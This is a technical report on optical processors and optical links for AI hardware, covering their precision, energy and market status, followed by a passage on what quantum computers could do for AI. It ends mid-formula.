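Inference, or running a finished model, leaves the weights unchanged, but training changes all of them at every step. A large training step spreads the overhead of reloading them across many examples. However, the matrix product that calculates the corrections to the weights, one of three in each step, multiplies two sets of numbers that are both new, so neither can be kept in place. The result is a full matrix of N² numbers that the machine has to detect and convert. Some designs feed in both sets as light, but they need either N² detectors or many passes.

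Training also needs more numerical precision than inference because it consists largely of small corrections to the weights. If a weight has 256 possible levels, rounding erases any correction smaller than half the step between levels. Developers can keep a more precise copy of the weights in digital memory, but this requires more conversions.

Some optical hardware can be used for training. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate for inference* describes a device that updates its weight 60 billion times a second and has been trained to classify and cluster small images. Its speed of 1.2 × 10^11 operations per second implies that it uses a new weight for each multiplication, so it loses the benefit of reusing weights. It has only two modulators, and Rubin is almost 150,000 times faster.

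### Noise and precision

Light arrives in separate photons, and their number varies at random. If a detector receives n photons on average, the typical error is √n, so telling 2^b levels apart takes roughly 4^b photons. Each additional bit of precision quadruples the light needed. It also doubles the energy used by the converter that reads the result, which would rise from 3.2 picojoules at 7 bits to about 25 at 10 bits.

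In practice, other errors usually limit precision first. Neighbouring pixels affect each other, parts drift as they warm up, and lenses are never perfectly aligned. McMahon says it is difficult for any analogue computer, optical or electronic, to exceed 10 bits of effective precision. Digital processors don't face this limit, because their designers can add circuits to represent numbers as precisely as they want.

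Neural networks tolerate low precision well enough that this problem is manageable in inference. Anderson and colleagues tested a simulated language model with 124 million weights, stored as 8-bit numbers. Its prediction error was 3.006 with inputs of about 10 bits and very precise outputs. With 5-bit inputs and 7-bit outputs, the error was almost the same, at 3.007, but with 5-bit outputs it rose to 3.40. GPUs also benefit from this tolerance, so it is no longer an advantage unique to analogue machines.

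### Size and lost light

An optical component can't be much smaller than the wavelength of the light it uses, which is several hundred nanometres even in the visible range. McMahon puts the density of optical chips at about a million components per square centimetre, compared with ten billion transistors for electronic chips. At that optical density, with one component per weight, the 10^8 weights of a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix would cover 100 square centimetres, the area of about twelve H100 dies.

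The comparison is somewhat unfair to optics. An optical component can perform a whole multiplication, a task that takes many transistors, and it can do so for several wavelengths at once. Heat also prevents electronic chips from switching more than a few per cent of their transistors in a cycle. Density is much less of a problem for free-space optics, since camera makers already fit more than 10^8 pixels into a few square centimetres.

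Holding the weights on an optical chip can take a lot of power. Many silicon designs set the delay in each waveguide with a small heater. *Spatial‐Wavelength Multiplexing Error‐Controlled Photonic Analog Computing System* reports heaters that use 2.2 milliwatts to shift a wave by half a cycle, which is low for the field. If the average setting takes half as much, 10^8 heaters would use 110 kilowatts. Liquid crystals need far less power, and phase-change materials need none to keep a weight, but Liu and colleagues note that phase-change materials switch slowly and wear out.

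Small losses of light also compound. In a standard mesh for N = 128, light passes through about 256 interferometers. If each one lost 2 per cent of the light, only 0.6 per cent would reach the detectors, and the laser would have to be correspondingly stronger to keep the signal above the noise.

### Nonlinear steps and memory

A neural network applies a nonlinear function, such as setting negative numbers to zero, between its matrix multiplications. Without this function, its layers would together be equivalent to a single matrix. Light is poorly suited to this step because beams in ordinary materials pass through each other unchanged. Many beams can therefore cross easily in a small space, but one beam can't readily switch or dim another the way a voltage controls a transistor.

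Certain crystals do respond nonlinearly and can turn light of one frequency into light of twice that frequency, with an amplitude proportional to the square of the original amplitude. The effect is usually weak, and the new light has the wrong wavelength for the next layer. Researchers at MIT have built a chip that carries out all the main steps of a small neural network without leaving the optical domain (MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency*), and Penn Engineering reports a chip that computes nonlinear functions by reshaping how light behaves. Most larger machines use electronics for the nonlinear step, which adds the overhead of converting signals between light and electronics.

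There is no good optical equivalent of memory chips. A layer's results normally have to be stored electronically until the next layer or a later part of the calculation needs them. Anderson and colleagues think that an easy way to store and reread data as light would remove many of the drawbacks of optical processors. It would avoid repeated conversions between light and electronic signals, but until somebody invents it, optical processors remain add-ons to electronic computers.

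### The machines so far

In 2025, *Nature* published papers on three of the most developed optical processors. Two came from companies that build meshes or similar circuits on chips, and the third came from Microsoft.

*Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, 2025) presents Lightmatter's processor, the optical processor closest to a general-purpose AI chip. Liu and colleagues, who call it Envise, report that it has four optical cores, each for a 128 × 128 matrix, stacked with electronic control chips. It ran an image classifier (ResNet), a language model (BERT) and programs that learn by trial and error. Without retraining, the classifier reached 97.8 per cent of the accuracy it has with 32-bit numbers on a standard set of small photographs. The processor compensates for imprecise converters by grouping numbers into blocks that share a scale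 factor, so that each block uses the converter's full range.

Envise performs 65.5 × 10^12 operations per second using 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power. That is 8.2 × 10^11 operations per joule, or 1,200 femtojoules per operation, about 15 times the figure in the table above for a matrix of this size. The B300 is about three times as efficient as Envise, and Rubin is more than eight times as efficient and 267 times as fast. The efficiency figures for the B300 and Rubin include cooling and networking. Envise's older 12-nanometre electronics account for some of the difference in efficiency.

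*An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes PACE, Lightelligence's processor. PACE has more than 16,000 optical components and multiplies by a 64 × 64 matrix in 3 nanoseconds, with an average precision of 7.61 bits. Physics World adds that the 64 inputs are binary. This suits PACE's main task, the Ising problem, which is to find the lowest-energy combination of many two-valued variables that influence each other. PACE multiplies by the same matrix repeatedly, and noise, which makes other calculations less accurate, helps it escape from poor solutions. Liu and colleagues say it is about 100 times faster than commercial GPUs at this task. That result concerns the delay before a small calculation finishes, where GPUs are weak, so it is little evidence of how PACE would perform on large language models.

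*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft machine that avoids converting its signal to digits at every step. It has 16 tiny light-emitting diodes, a modulator for the weights, 16 detectors, and analogue circuits that apply the nonlinear function and feed the result back to the diodes. The signal goes round this loop about once every 20 nanoseconds, and the machine converts it to digits only after it stops changing. The loop also corrects some of its noise, because each round pulls the signal back towards the same final state.

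The loop holds 256 weights, or 4,096 if the machine handles 16 sets in turn. The machine classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, fitted simple curves, reconstructed a line of a test image for medical scanners and settled a simulated batch of financial transactions. Before it classified a picture, a digital computer reduced the picture from 784 numbers to 16. That step takes 12,544 weights, compared with 256 in the optical part. A digital computer also did the training.

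Kalinin and colleagues project that a larger version with 100 million weights would use 800 watts and perform 5 × 10^14 operations per joule, over 100 times as many as the GPUs they compare it with and about 70 times as many as Rubin. The present machine's diodes work at 200 megahertz, while the projection needs about 2 gigahertz, and each weight takes up 120 pixels of the modulator instead of one. The networks it runs also need about nine rounds of the loop for each input. If an ordinary network can do the same job in one pass, the extra rounds cancel most of the hundredfold gain. Kalinin and colleagues say that such looping networks may reason better than ordinary ones, but the simple image tests could not show this.

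Two systems described in 2026 are smaller still. *LightIN* describes a chip that can switch between computing, networking and encryption. It multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with a precision of 6.22 bits and recognises simple images in 260 trillionths of a second. The processor in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* has nine inputs and three outputs and fits in a rack. It completes a whole multiplication within one tick of its input signal, which is useful when a fast response matters more than the amount of computing done.

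| Machine | Matrix | Precision | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envise | four of 128 × 128 | shared scale factors for blocks | 8.2 × 10^11 |
| Microsoft's analogue optical computer | 16 × 16 | 9-bit weights | 5 × 10^14, projected for 10^8 weights |
| *LightIN* | 4 × 4 | 6.22 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| Rubin, for comparison | | 8-bit numbers | 7.0 × 10^12 |

None of the measured figures reaches that of a current GPU. In *A New Kind of Computer*, Lightmatter describes its processor as a look ahead to what may come and says the problem to solve today is connecting chips to each other.

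### The case for a hundredfold gain

The best argument for optical processors is therefore about machines that don't exist yet. Anderson and colleagues make it in the most detail. They studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models, because these use very large matrices. Their experimental machine consisted of a 2016 smartphone display, a modulator and a camera. It computed a sample of about 10,000 sums from a transformer, one at a time. The researchers averaged repeated runs to remove the random noise. They then simulated the whole network with the remaining errors, and it worked nearly as well as on a digital computer. The experiment supports the claim that transformers tolerate optical errors, but the researchers calculated the energy savings rather than measuring them.

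According to that calculation, an optical processor would use about 140 times less energy than NVIDIA's A100 for a model with 530 billion weights, and about 8,500 times less for a hypothetical model with 4 quadrillion. For small models it would save no energy. Although the A100 is now old, the comparison still holds for current GPUs, because the calculation used 300 femtojoules for a multiplication and an addition together on the A100, and Rubin uses about 290 on 8-bit numbers.

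The hardware would need N = 10,000 and one matrix multiplication every 0.1 nanoseconds. It would then perform 2 × 10^18 operations per second, as many as 114 Rubin chips. Its converters and memory would use about 2 kilowatts, less than one Rubin chip uses when its share of the site's power is included. McMahon considers a free-space machine of this size the most promising route, but at the slower rate of one matrix multiplication per nanosecond. He says all the necessary parts exist, but combining them is a major engineering project. His group has built a machine that does more than 500,000 multiplications in one pass of light, but its slow input and output make it many orders of magnitude slower than an electronic processor.

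The 8,500-fold gain over the A100 looks uncertain because *Optical Transformers* uses two different values for the power needed to hold each weight. The main text assumes 5.6 microwatts, while the appendix uses about 0.2. At ten billion multiplications a second per weight, the higher value alone amounts to 0.56 femtojoules per multiplication, which would limit the gain to about 540-fold. The hundredfold gain for existing models would still hold.

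The energy advantage of optical processors depends on which operations a model spends its time on. In a transformer, attention compares the words of a text with each other. Both sides of the comparison change with every text, so there are no fixed weights to keep in place, and converting between electronic and optical signals uses a lot of energy for little arithmetic. Anderson and colleagues argue that model designers have been shifting work from attention to layers with fixed weights. But they assumed texts of about 2,000 words or word fragments, and current models often handle hundreds of thousands. A text 100 times as long needs about 100 times as much attention work for each new word.

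Electronic processors are also improving, by a factor of ten every seven years according to Anderson and colleagues, who still expect an optical advantage of several orders of magnitude if the hardware takes ten years to build. At that rate, GPUs would improve 27-fold in ten years and reduce a 140-fold advantage to about fivefold. Better converters and memory would help optical processors as well. Anderson and colleagues estimate a 1,900-fold advantage over the A100 for the same model, assuming converters twice as efficient, 4-bit numbers and memory access that uses much less energy, but they apply none of these improvements to the A100.

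McMahon doubts that optical processors will first succeed as replacements for GPUs. He suggests avoiding the problem of conversion by using them for tasks in which the data are already light, such as processing a scene before a camera records it or cleaning up signals in optical fibres. Data centres might also become suitable if their chips exchange data through optical links. Electronic processors would then have to convert the data too, so conversion would no longer put optical processors at a special disadvantage.

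In principle, multiplying by interference can use less energy than the Landauer limit for digital multiplication, because interference erases no information. Projections for actual machines are much more modest. An optical processor with N = 10,000 would perform about 10^15 operations per joule, and Microsoft projects half that. The middle estimate of Ho and colleagues for the limit of conventional silicon, adjusted to 8-bit numbers, is 1.2 × 10^15. Optics might reach this level sooner than silicon does, but going well beyond it would require matrices even larger than 10,000 × 10,000 or a way to keep the data in optical form. The effect on FLOP per dollar is harder to estimate, since electricity is a small part of the price of computing. It would depend mostly on what it costs to make a machine that does the work of a hundred GPUs, which can't be worked out from the physics of light alone.

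## Optical processors and optical links on the market

AI data centres already contain a lot of optical hardware, but nearly all of it moves data and does no arithmetic. An optical link turns bits into light at one chip or server and back into bits at another. An optical switch directs light from one fibre into another. An optical processor computes new numbers from the ones it receives, such as the weighted sums in a neural network layer. Makers build all three from similar parts and call all three photonic, but a reader can tell a processor from the other two by comparing the data that enter and leave the optical part, which are the same in a working link or switch.

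### Hard cases

The British company Lumai offers a server in which an optical unit does the core matrix arithmetic and digital chips handle control and software, according to Lumai (2026). The optical unit counts as an optical processor because it uses light to compute new numbers. It counts even though the server also uses electronics, since every large optical processor so far depends on electronics for memory.

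A GPU package with optical connections is an electronic processor with optical links, and so is Hummingbird, a chip from the Chinese company Lightelligence. MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2026) describes Hummingbird as a processor, but it uses light only to carry data between the 64 cores on the chip.

PsiQuantum, a company that develops quantum computers, has made a switch with eight inputs and eight outputs on a silicon chip. Mathematically, the switch multiplies a list of eight signals by a matrix that has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros everywhere else. This only reorders the signals, so the switch routes data and does no useful arithmetic.

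Here, an optical computer for sale means a server or plug-in card that does a substantial part of its arithmetic with light and that an outside customer can order and pay for. This excludes laboratory machines, free trials and products with only a launch date. A machine that a cloud company buys and rents to many users counts once.

### Q.ANT

Three companies illustrate how far optical processors had come by November 2026: Q.ANT in Stuttgart, Lumai in Oxford and Lightelligence in Shanghai.

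| | Sold or offered for sale | On trial | Only simulated | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q.ANT | Second-generation processors, installed at research centres | Pilot at the cloud provider IONOS | 4- to 5-fold energy saving | New commercial systems for the second half of 2027 |
| Lumai | | Iris Nova server | | Iris Aura and Tetra servers |
| Lightelligence | Optical computing cards | | | |

Q.ANT has the best-documented sales. The company, a spin-off from the laser and machine-tool maker Trumpf, launched its first commercial product, an optical card in a rack-mounted server, in November 2024 (Optics and Photonics News, *Q.ANT Launches Photonic Processor*). A year later, it was shipping servers to "selected partners" (Q.ANT, 2025). Its second-generation cards now run at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich and at Jülich, and ap Verlag's *Photonische Prozessoren* describes another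 test system at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In Harold's *Executive interview*, Q.ANT's chief executive, Michael Förtsch, says that the computing centres buy the systems commercially and offer them to scientists who want to develop applications. These sales meet the definition above, but the buyers are mostly paying to find out what the machines can do.

In May 2026, Q.ANT (2026) named IONOS, a cloud provider with about 6.8 million customers, as its first commercial customer. According to *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера*, the pilot in IONOS' data centres has since begun, and more than 30 engineering teams are developing models for the hardware. The pilot is meant to test whether the processors are reliable in an ordinary cloud and to let developers experiment with them.

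At Q.ANT, Förtsch wants to make complicated nonlinear functions almost as efficient to compute as multiplication, so that developers can use networks that need less data. The company isn't trying to replace GPUs, and he told Harold that for large matrix multiplications he "would still vote for the GPU today". He says such a network needed a fiftieth of the data in one image-generation example, and he expects a six- to eightfold reduction for a standard image classifier. Part of any such saving would come from the smaller network rather than the optical hardware, so a fair test would also run the same network on a GPU. According to the analyst firm Jon Peddie Research, Förtsch acknowledges that the return on investment is still elusive for running large language models, the largest market for AI chips.

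Even so, Q.ANT showed a language model using its newest processor, the NPU Gen 2+, at a supercomputing conference in Chicago in November 2026. An AMD GPU ran most of the model, and the optical card calculated a discrete Fourier transform, which replaced one of the expensive parts of attention. The transform splits a list of N numbers x_0 to x_(N−1) into waves of different frequencies:

X_k = x_0 + x_1 e^(−2πik/N) + x_2 e^(−4πik/N) + … + x_(N−1) e^(−2πik(N−1)/N)

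The discrete Fourier transform suits optics well because it multiplies by a matrix that never changes. But electronic chips can compute it with the fast Fourier transform, which for 1,024 inputs takes about 5,000 multiplications instead of about a million. The optical card still has to convert every input and output, so it saves far less arithmetic per conversion than it would with an ordinary matrix of the same size.

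The demonstration included no figures for speed or energy (*ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре*, 2026). According to Peddie's *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light* (2026), commercial systems that combine the new processor with the existing one are due in the second half of 2027.

### Q.ANT's energy figures

Q.ANT's efficiency claims are hard to reconcile. In 2024 it promised that its first processor would be 30 times as energy-efficient as conventional chips. Q.ANT's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) reports that the second generation uses a sixth of the energy of the first on typical workloads. Together these claims would make the new processor about 180 times as efficient as conventional chips, yet in May Q.ANT still claimed up to 30 times, citing its own benchmarks. In June, Q.ANT (2026) called the 30-fold gain a target for matrix operations "at the photonic circuit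 level". A figure for the optical circuit alone can leave out the converters and memory, which use most of the energy in an optical processor.

Q.ANT has simulated a four- to fivefold energy saving for a whole system of optical processors, GPUs and general-purpose processors. Förtsch stressed that nobody has yet demonstrated this on real hardware. Even if the optical processors really use a thirtieth of the energy, a saving that large would require them to take over tasks that originally used 78 to 83 per cent of the total.

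The tests at the Leibniz centre measured real machines, but Q.ANT's published results compare its second generation with its first. The second generation multiplied matrices more than 50 times as fast and ran an image classifier 25 times as fast. A large improvement on a slow first product may still leave the second far behind a GPU. According to Astera, a Russian IT site, independent tests on a wide range of tasks have yet to confirm the technology's advantages.

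### An order for 100,000

Q.ANT says it is ready to take an order for 100,000 processors but isn't sure its suppliers could deliver enough parts. Nobody has announced such an order. In a company profile published by BMDS, Germany's digital ministry, Q.ANT puts the capacity of its Stuttgart pilot line at 50,000 chips a year and aims for industrial production in two to three years. At one chip per processor, the order would take the pilot line two years at full capacity.

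Q.ANT should be able to expand production more easily than a GPU maker, because it makes its chips with 90-nanometre equipment in a factory from the 1990s, and many older factories have similar equipment. Förtsch is looking for manufacturers to license the design. He expects adoption to be harder than production, because developers first have to learn what the machines are good for. A compiler from Daisytuner can already translate programs written in PyTorch, a standard AI programming framework, for Q.ANT's processor, but models designed purely for GPUs need changes to benefit from the processor.

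### Lumai and Lightelligence

Lumai competes with GPUs more directly. Its Iris Nova server, open to outside evaluation since April 2026, runs versions of Meta's Llama language model with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The company says Iris Nova is the first optical system to run models with billions of weights in real time. Its free-space design leaves room for large matrices.

The hardware still can't hold all of the bigger model's weights optically at once. At ten million pixels per modulator, 70 billion weights would need 7,000 modulators, so the server presumably has to keep reloading weights. That may explain why Lumai recommends it for the stage in which a model processes the user's question, when the server can use each set of weights many times before loading the next.

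Lumai claims its system uses up to 90 per cent less energy than conventional systems, but its announcement doesn't identify the GPU in the comparison or give a measured speed or power. Even if the claim is right, it would reduce the cost of compute only modestly, because electricity and cooling are a small part of that cost. A server that matched NVIDIA's Rubin in speed and purchase price but used a tenth of the power would cost about 12 per cent less per hour. A larger gain in FLOP per dollar would require a cheaper or faster machine, and Lumai has promised low costs without naming a price.

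Lightelligence sells both optical computing cards and optical links. Its newer computing card, PACE 2, multiplies by a 128 × 128 matrix, compared with 64 × 64 for the original PACE. The original was a hundred times faster on the Ising problem than NVIDIA's RTX 3080, but that is a gaming GPU from 2020, so the result is weak evidence of how PACE compares with current data centre chips.

Lightelligence's revenue grew from 38 million yuan in 2023 to 60 million in 2024 and 106 million (about $16 million) in 2025, according to MForum.ru, which doesn't report links and computing separately. If all the 2025 revenue had come from computing cards priced like a $30,000 GPU, the company would have sold roughly 530 cards. The number would be higher if the cards were cheaper and lower if some of the revenue came from links.

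Investors expect much larger sales. Lightelligence's shares opened about 380 per cent above their offer price when they began trading in Hong Kong in April 2026, as RTP's *Fabricante chinesa de chips fotónicos estreia-se em Hong Kong* reported. The company lost about 1.3 billion yuan in 2025, more than 12 times its revenue.

### Lightmatter's change of business

Lightmatter published results from its Envise processor in *Nature* in April 2025, but it now sells products for optical links instead. In May 2026, Lightmatter (2026) listed Passage, which connects chips by light, and Guide, which supplies the laser light for such connections. The company still called itself "the leader in photonic (super)computing", although neither product computes.

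The new version of Lightmatter's Guide is a liquid-cooled card with dozens of lasers that supplies light to up to 64 fibres. The light supports 256 channels of 200 gigabits per second each, or 51.2 terabits per second in total. Lightmatter planned to send the first samples to customers in the last quarter of 2026.

The announcement doesn't explain why the company changed direction, but Lightmatter has said elsewhere that connecting chips is the problem to solve today. Förtsch, a competitor, gave Harold a less flattering account, saying that by 2024 Lightmatter "had not succeeded in building its first processor". The *Nature* paper shows a working processor, so his claim can be true only of a commercial product.

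*Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* describes the same move among optical computing start-ups in general and calls it a bad sign for optical computers. Optical parts are larger than transistors but must be just as precise, so they cost more to make. The post still ranks optics as the most promising alternative to conventional chips, because one optical part can carry many signals at once. A component that costs 10 times as much might carry 100 times as much information. Links can use this advantage right away, and experience mass-producing them might later lower the cost of optical processors.

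### Why links reached volume first

Sending data with light is easier than computing with it. A link usually has to distinguish only two or four levels of brightness, while an analogue processor with 8-bit results has to distinguish 256. Each extra bit requires four times as much light, as explained earlier, so 256 levels require about 4,000 times as much light as four. A link can also send extra bits that let the receiver find and correct errors. An analogue sum doesn't include such bits, and an error in it passes into the next layer of the network.

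Optical links are also easier to adopt than optical processors. A link that replaces a copper cable delivers the same bits, so programs need few or no changes. Links also face weaker competition. Copper loses more of the signal as cables get longer and data rates rise, whereas optical processors compete with GPUs, which are still improving quickly.

The industry also had decades of practice in telecommunications. IO+'s *AI is photonics’ killer app. Can chipmakers keep up?* (2026) cites Anna Tatarczak of the component maker Coherent, who says the energy needed to send a bit optically fell 40-fold over two decades. Johan Feenstra, head of the Dutch chipmaker SMART Photonics, expects the industry to go from thousands of units to hundreds of millions and eventually billions. He thinks supply limits growth more than demand does. Feenstra has an interest in the forecast because his company sells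 these chips, but factories are getting orders. In March 2026, OpenLight (2026) announced the first volume production order for its link chips with built-in lasers, without giving the quantity.

Revenue shows the difference in scale more clearly. Ligent, a Chinese maker of optical transceivers (the modules that convert between electrical signals and light), had revenue of 5.39 billion yuan in the six months to 30 June, according to The Standard's *China's Ligent closes up 4.6pc in Hong Kong debut*. That is about 50 times Lightelligence's revenue for the whole of 2025. Some of Ligent's revenue comes from network terminals and from customers outside AI, but it is only one of many suppliers.

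### Optical switches

An ordinary network switch turns incoming light into electrical signals, reads where each packet of data should go, and turns the data back into light. An optical circuit switch leaves the data as light and keeps a path open between two fibres until an operator changes it. Skipping the conversion saves energy and time, but the switch can't route individual packets, so data centres use it alongside ordinary switches.

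Google has installed tens of thousands of optical circuit switches, according to Tom's Hardware's *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*. Each contains tiny movable mirrors and has 136 ports. Google uses them to change how many of its TPU chips work together and to route data around failed chips. The research firm Cignal AI expects most optical circuit switches to be used at Google until the end of the decade. Elsewhere, they are still in early trials.

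PsiQuantum's switch has no moving parts. It loses 24 per cent of the light in the company's own tests, which nobody has independently verified, and typical data centre equipment tolerates losing about half. But the prototype has only eight ports, and light passes through more components in a switch with more ports. PsiQuantum has sent a 64-port design to be manufactured and expects slightly higher losses in larger devices. It can reconfigure its prototype in under three milliseconds, which is fast enough for the ways Google uses its own switches. The company hopes that making switches in volume for data centres will improve the parts it needs for quantum computers.

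### What links add to usable compute

Links affect how much of a cluster's arithmetic speed a program can use. If a cluster has n chips, each with a peak speed of F, and they spend a fraction u of their time calculating at that speed, then

useful FLOP/s = n × F × u

Optical links can increase n by letting more chips in more racks work as one machine. Lightmatter designed its lasers for groups of a thousand processors or more. But the buyer still has to pay for every additional chip. Links can also increase u by shortening the time that chips wait for data from each other, but they don't change F.

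Raising u can increase useful speed only up to the chips' peak. Suppose that 1,000 B300 chips, with a combined peak of 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, spend half their time calculating and half waiting for the network. They perform 2.25 × 10^18 useful FLOP/s. Links that halve the waiting time would raise this to 3 × 10^18, and links that eliminate it would raise it to the peak of 4.5 × 10^18, double the original speed. In practice the gain is smaller, because chips also wait for their own memory. All the channels that one new Guide card supports together carry 6.4 × 10^12 bytes per second, less than a single B300 reads from its own memory.

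Better optical links can make existing chips more productive and may be necessary for very large training runs. But they can't provide the repeated gains in FLOP per dollar that the biological anchors model assumes late in the century.

### What would show that optical processors had arrived

Repeat orders would be better evidence than first orders, because a customer who buys again has already seen how the machine performs. The Leibniz centre has moved from Q.ANT's first generation to its second, which is close to a repeat order, but testing new kinds of computer is part of a research centre's job. It would be stronger evidence if IONOS ordered many more processors after its pilot because paying users had filled the capacity of the first ones.

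Independent benchmarks would have to compare an optical server with a current GPU on the same model at the same accuracy. They should measure the power used by the whole server, including lasers, converters and memory, and report the purchase price so that buyers can work out the cost per answer. If the optical server runs a smaller or redesigned network, the GPU should also run the version that works best on it.

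Training would be the hardest test, because engineers would first have to overcome two of the main weaknesses of optical arithmetic, slow weight changes and low precision. Lumai designed Iris for inference, and Q.ANT's demonstrations in June used a diffusion model and a time-series predictor that were already trained.

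## What quantum computers could and could not do for AI

Optical processors and GPUs both speed up matrix multiplication, so a buyer can compare them by FLOP per joule or FLOP per dollar. A quantum computer multiplies matrices extremely slowly, but it can solve certain problems in far fewer steps than a classical computer. It could help AI only if some of those problems matter in training or running a model, and if the saving in steps makes up for how long each step takes.

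### Qubits, interference and measurement

A conventional bit is either 0 or 1. The state of a qubit consists of two numbers called amplitudes, a for 0 and b for 1. Amplitudes can be complex numbers, but real ones are enough here. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability a² and 1 with probability b², and destroys the original amplitudes. Amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel, as light waves do in an interferometer.

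One quantum operation changes a qubit's amplitudes for 0 and 1 from (a, b) to ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). It turns a definite 0, or (1, 0), into (0.71, 0.71), and a measurement would then give 0 or 1 with equal probability. Applying the operation again without measuring restores (1, 0), because the two contributions to the amplitude for 1 cancel. But if the program reverses the sign of the second amplitude between the two applications, the qubit ends up as a definite 1.

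This is enough for a small speedup. Suppose a function f gives 0 or 1 for each of two inputs, and we want to know whether f(0) and f(1) are equal. A conventional computer has to evaluate f twice, but a quantum computer only has to evaluate it once. It does so between the two operations, by reversing the sign of each amplitude whose input gives f = 1. The final measurement gives 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.

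A set of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for each combination of zeros and ones, and a single operation can change all of them. But a measurement returns only one combination, which is n bits of information, so it is misleading to say, as people often do, that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. An algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel before the measurement, and researchers know how to do this for only a few kinds of problem.

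### Gate-based machines, annealers and teaching machines

A gate-based quantum computer applies a programmed sequence of operations, called gates, to its qubits. With enough reliable qubits, it could run any quantum algorithm. The speedups discussed below are for machines of this type.

A quantum annealer only searches for the lowest-energy combination in the Ising problem, which is also the main task of Lightelligence's optical processor PACE. The annealer starts in a state where all combinations are equally likely, then slowly turns up the interactions that describe the problem. Annealers can have thousands of qubits, but they can't run the algorithms with proven speedups. They were also the first quantum computers on the market. The Canadian company D-Wave delivered one to Lockheed Martin in 2011, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *A Commercial History of Quantum Computing (1999-2026)*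 (2026).

Quantum computers built for teaching are real gate-based machines with two or three qubits. *SpinQ Gemini* (2021) describes a two-qubit model from the Chinese company SpinQ that costs less than $50,000, weighs 55 kilograms and works at room temperature. It uses the magnetism of atomic nuclei, as medical MRI scanners do. Students can run short programs on it and see real noise, but any laptop can simulate two qubits by tracking four numbers.

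### Physical and logical qubits

Heat, vibration and stray fields easily disturb the physical qubits in today's machines. Live Science's *World's 1st fault-tolerant quantum computer launching this year* (2024) puts their failure rate at roughly 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in a billion billion for conventional bits. A long calculation therefore needs logical qubits, each of which spreads its information over many physical ones. Because reading a qubit directly would destroy its state, the machine repeatedly measures whether certain groups of qubits still match, and a conventional computer uses the mismatches to work out which errors to correct.

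In quantum error correction, adding physical qubits makes a logical qubit more reliable only if the physical qubits' error rate is below a certain threshold. Above it, more qubits add more errors. In October 2026, the American-British company Quantinuum (2026) reported logical qubits on its Helios machine that had about five errors per million rounds of checking. The error rate fell by an average factor of 12 each time the logical qubit grew, from 7 physical qubits to 19 and then to 37.

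To get from five errors in a million to one in a trillion, Quantinuum must cut the error rate by a factor of 12 six or seven more times. If the code keeps growing in the same pattern, each logical qubit would need about 270 to 330 physical ones. This agrees with the company's projection of 30,000 physical qubits for 100 logical qubits at that error rate, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026).

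Error correction also makes a quantum computer slow. A quantum computer carries out ordinary logic with the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. In the surface code, the most studied error-correcting code, the machine can't apply this gate directly to logical qubits. It has to prepare many noisy copies of a special state, purify them into a better copy and use that up in the gate. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that each gate would take 170 microseconds on a machine with superconducting qubits. A machine that uses trapped ions, as Helios does, would take about 17 milliseconds. A conventional chip performs a comparable operation in well under a nanosecond.

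### How many FLOP a quantum computer could perform

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer's *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (2023) compares a single chip like NVIDIA's A100 with a quantum computer that might exist in a few decades. It assumes the quantum computer has 10,000 logical qubits, a gate time of 10 microseconds and the ability to operate on all its qubits at once. It estimates that each logical qubit would require about 1,900 physical qubits, or roughly 19 million in total.

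This machine would need 200 gates in sequence, or 2 milliseconds, to multiply two 16-bit numbers. Each multiplier would occupy about 474 logical qubits, mostly to prepare the special states, so the machine could fit 21 multipliers. Together they would perform 10,500 multiplications per second, compared with 1.95 × 10^14 for the A100. If the machine cost $10 million and ran for five years, a dollar would buy about 3 × 10^5 FLOP, counting an addition with each multiplication. A dollar buys about 4 × 10^18 FLOP on NVIDIA's Rubin at peak speed.

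According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of an American research workshop, quantum hardware will probably never perform elementary operations faster than conventional hardware. Any advantage must come from needing fewer operations. In Cotra's model, a quantum computer would therefore act like a better algorithm for certain tasks and leave the price of a FLOP unchanged.

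### When a quadratic speedup breaks even

The best-known general speedup comes from Grover's algorithm, which finds one right answer among N options in roughly √N steps. Every option starts with an amplitude of 1/√N. In each step, the machine reverses the sign of the right option's amplitude and then makes all the amplitudes interfere, which at first raises the right one by about 2/√N. After about 0.8√N steps, the right option's amplitude is close to 1, and a measurement will almost certainly find the answer. A conventional search tries about half the options on average. Similar methods also give a quadratic speedup, meaning a reduction from N steps to about √N, for many problems in optimisation, statistics and machine learning.

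Suppose that a chip performs 10^15 steps per second and a quantum computer performs 10^4 error-corrected steps per second. For a problem that takes N steps on the chip and √N on the quantum computer, the two finish together when

N / 10^15 = √N / 10^4

This gives √N = 10^11, or N = 10^22 classical steps. At that size both machines need 10^7 seconds, about 116 days, and the chip is faster on any smaller problem. The quantum computer would finish ten times sooner than the chip only on a problem 100 times larger, which it would need more than three years to solve.

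If P chips share the search equally, the break-even time rises to P × 116 days, which is about 3 years for 10 chips and 317 years for 1,000. Dividing the quantum search among several quantum computers would shorten the break-even time, but bringing it back down to 116 days would require one quantum computer for every chip.

Babbush and colleagues, who work on quantum computers at Google, give a general formula. If a quantum computer needs M repetitions of some calculation and a conventional computer needs M^d, the break-even time is

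T = t_Q × (t_Q × S / t_C)^(1/(d − 1))

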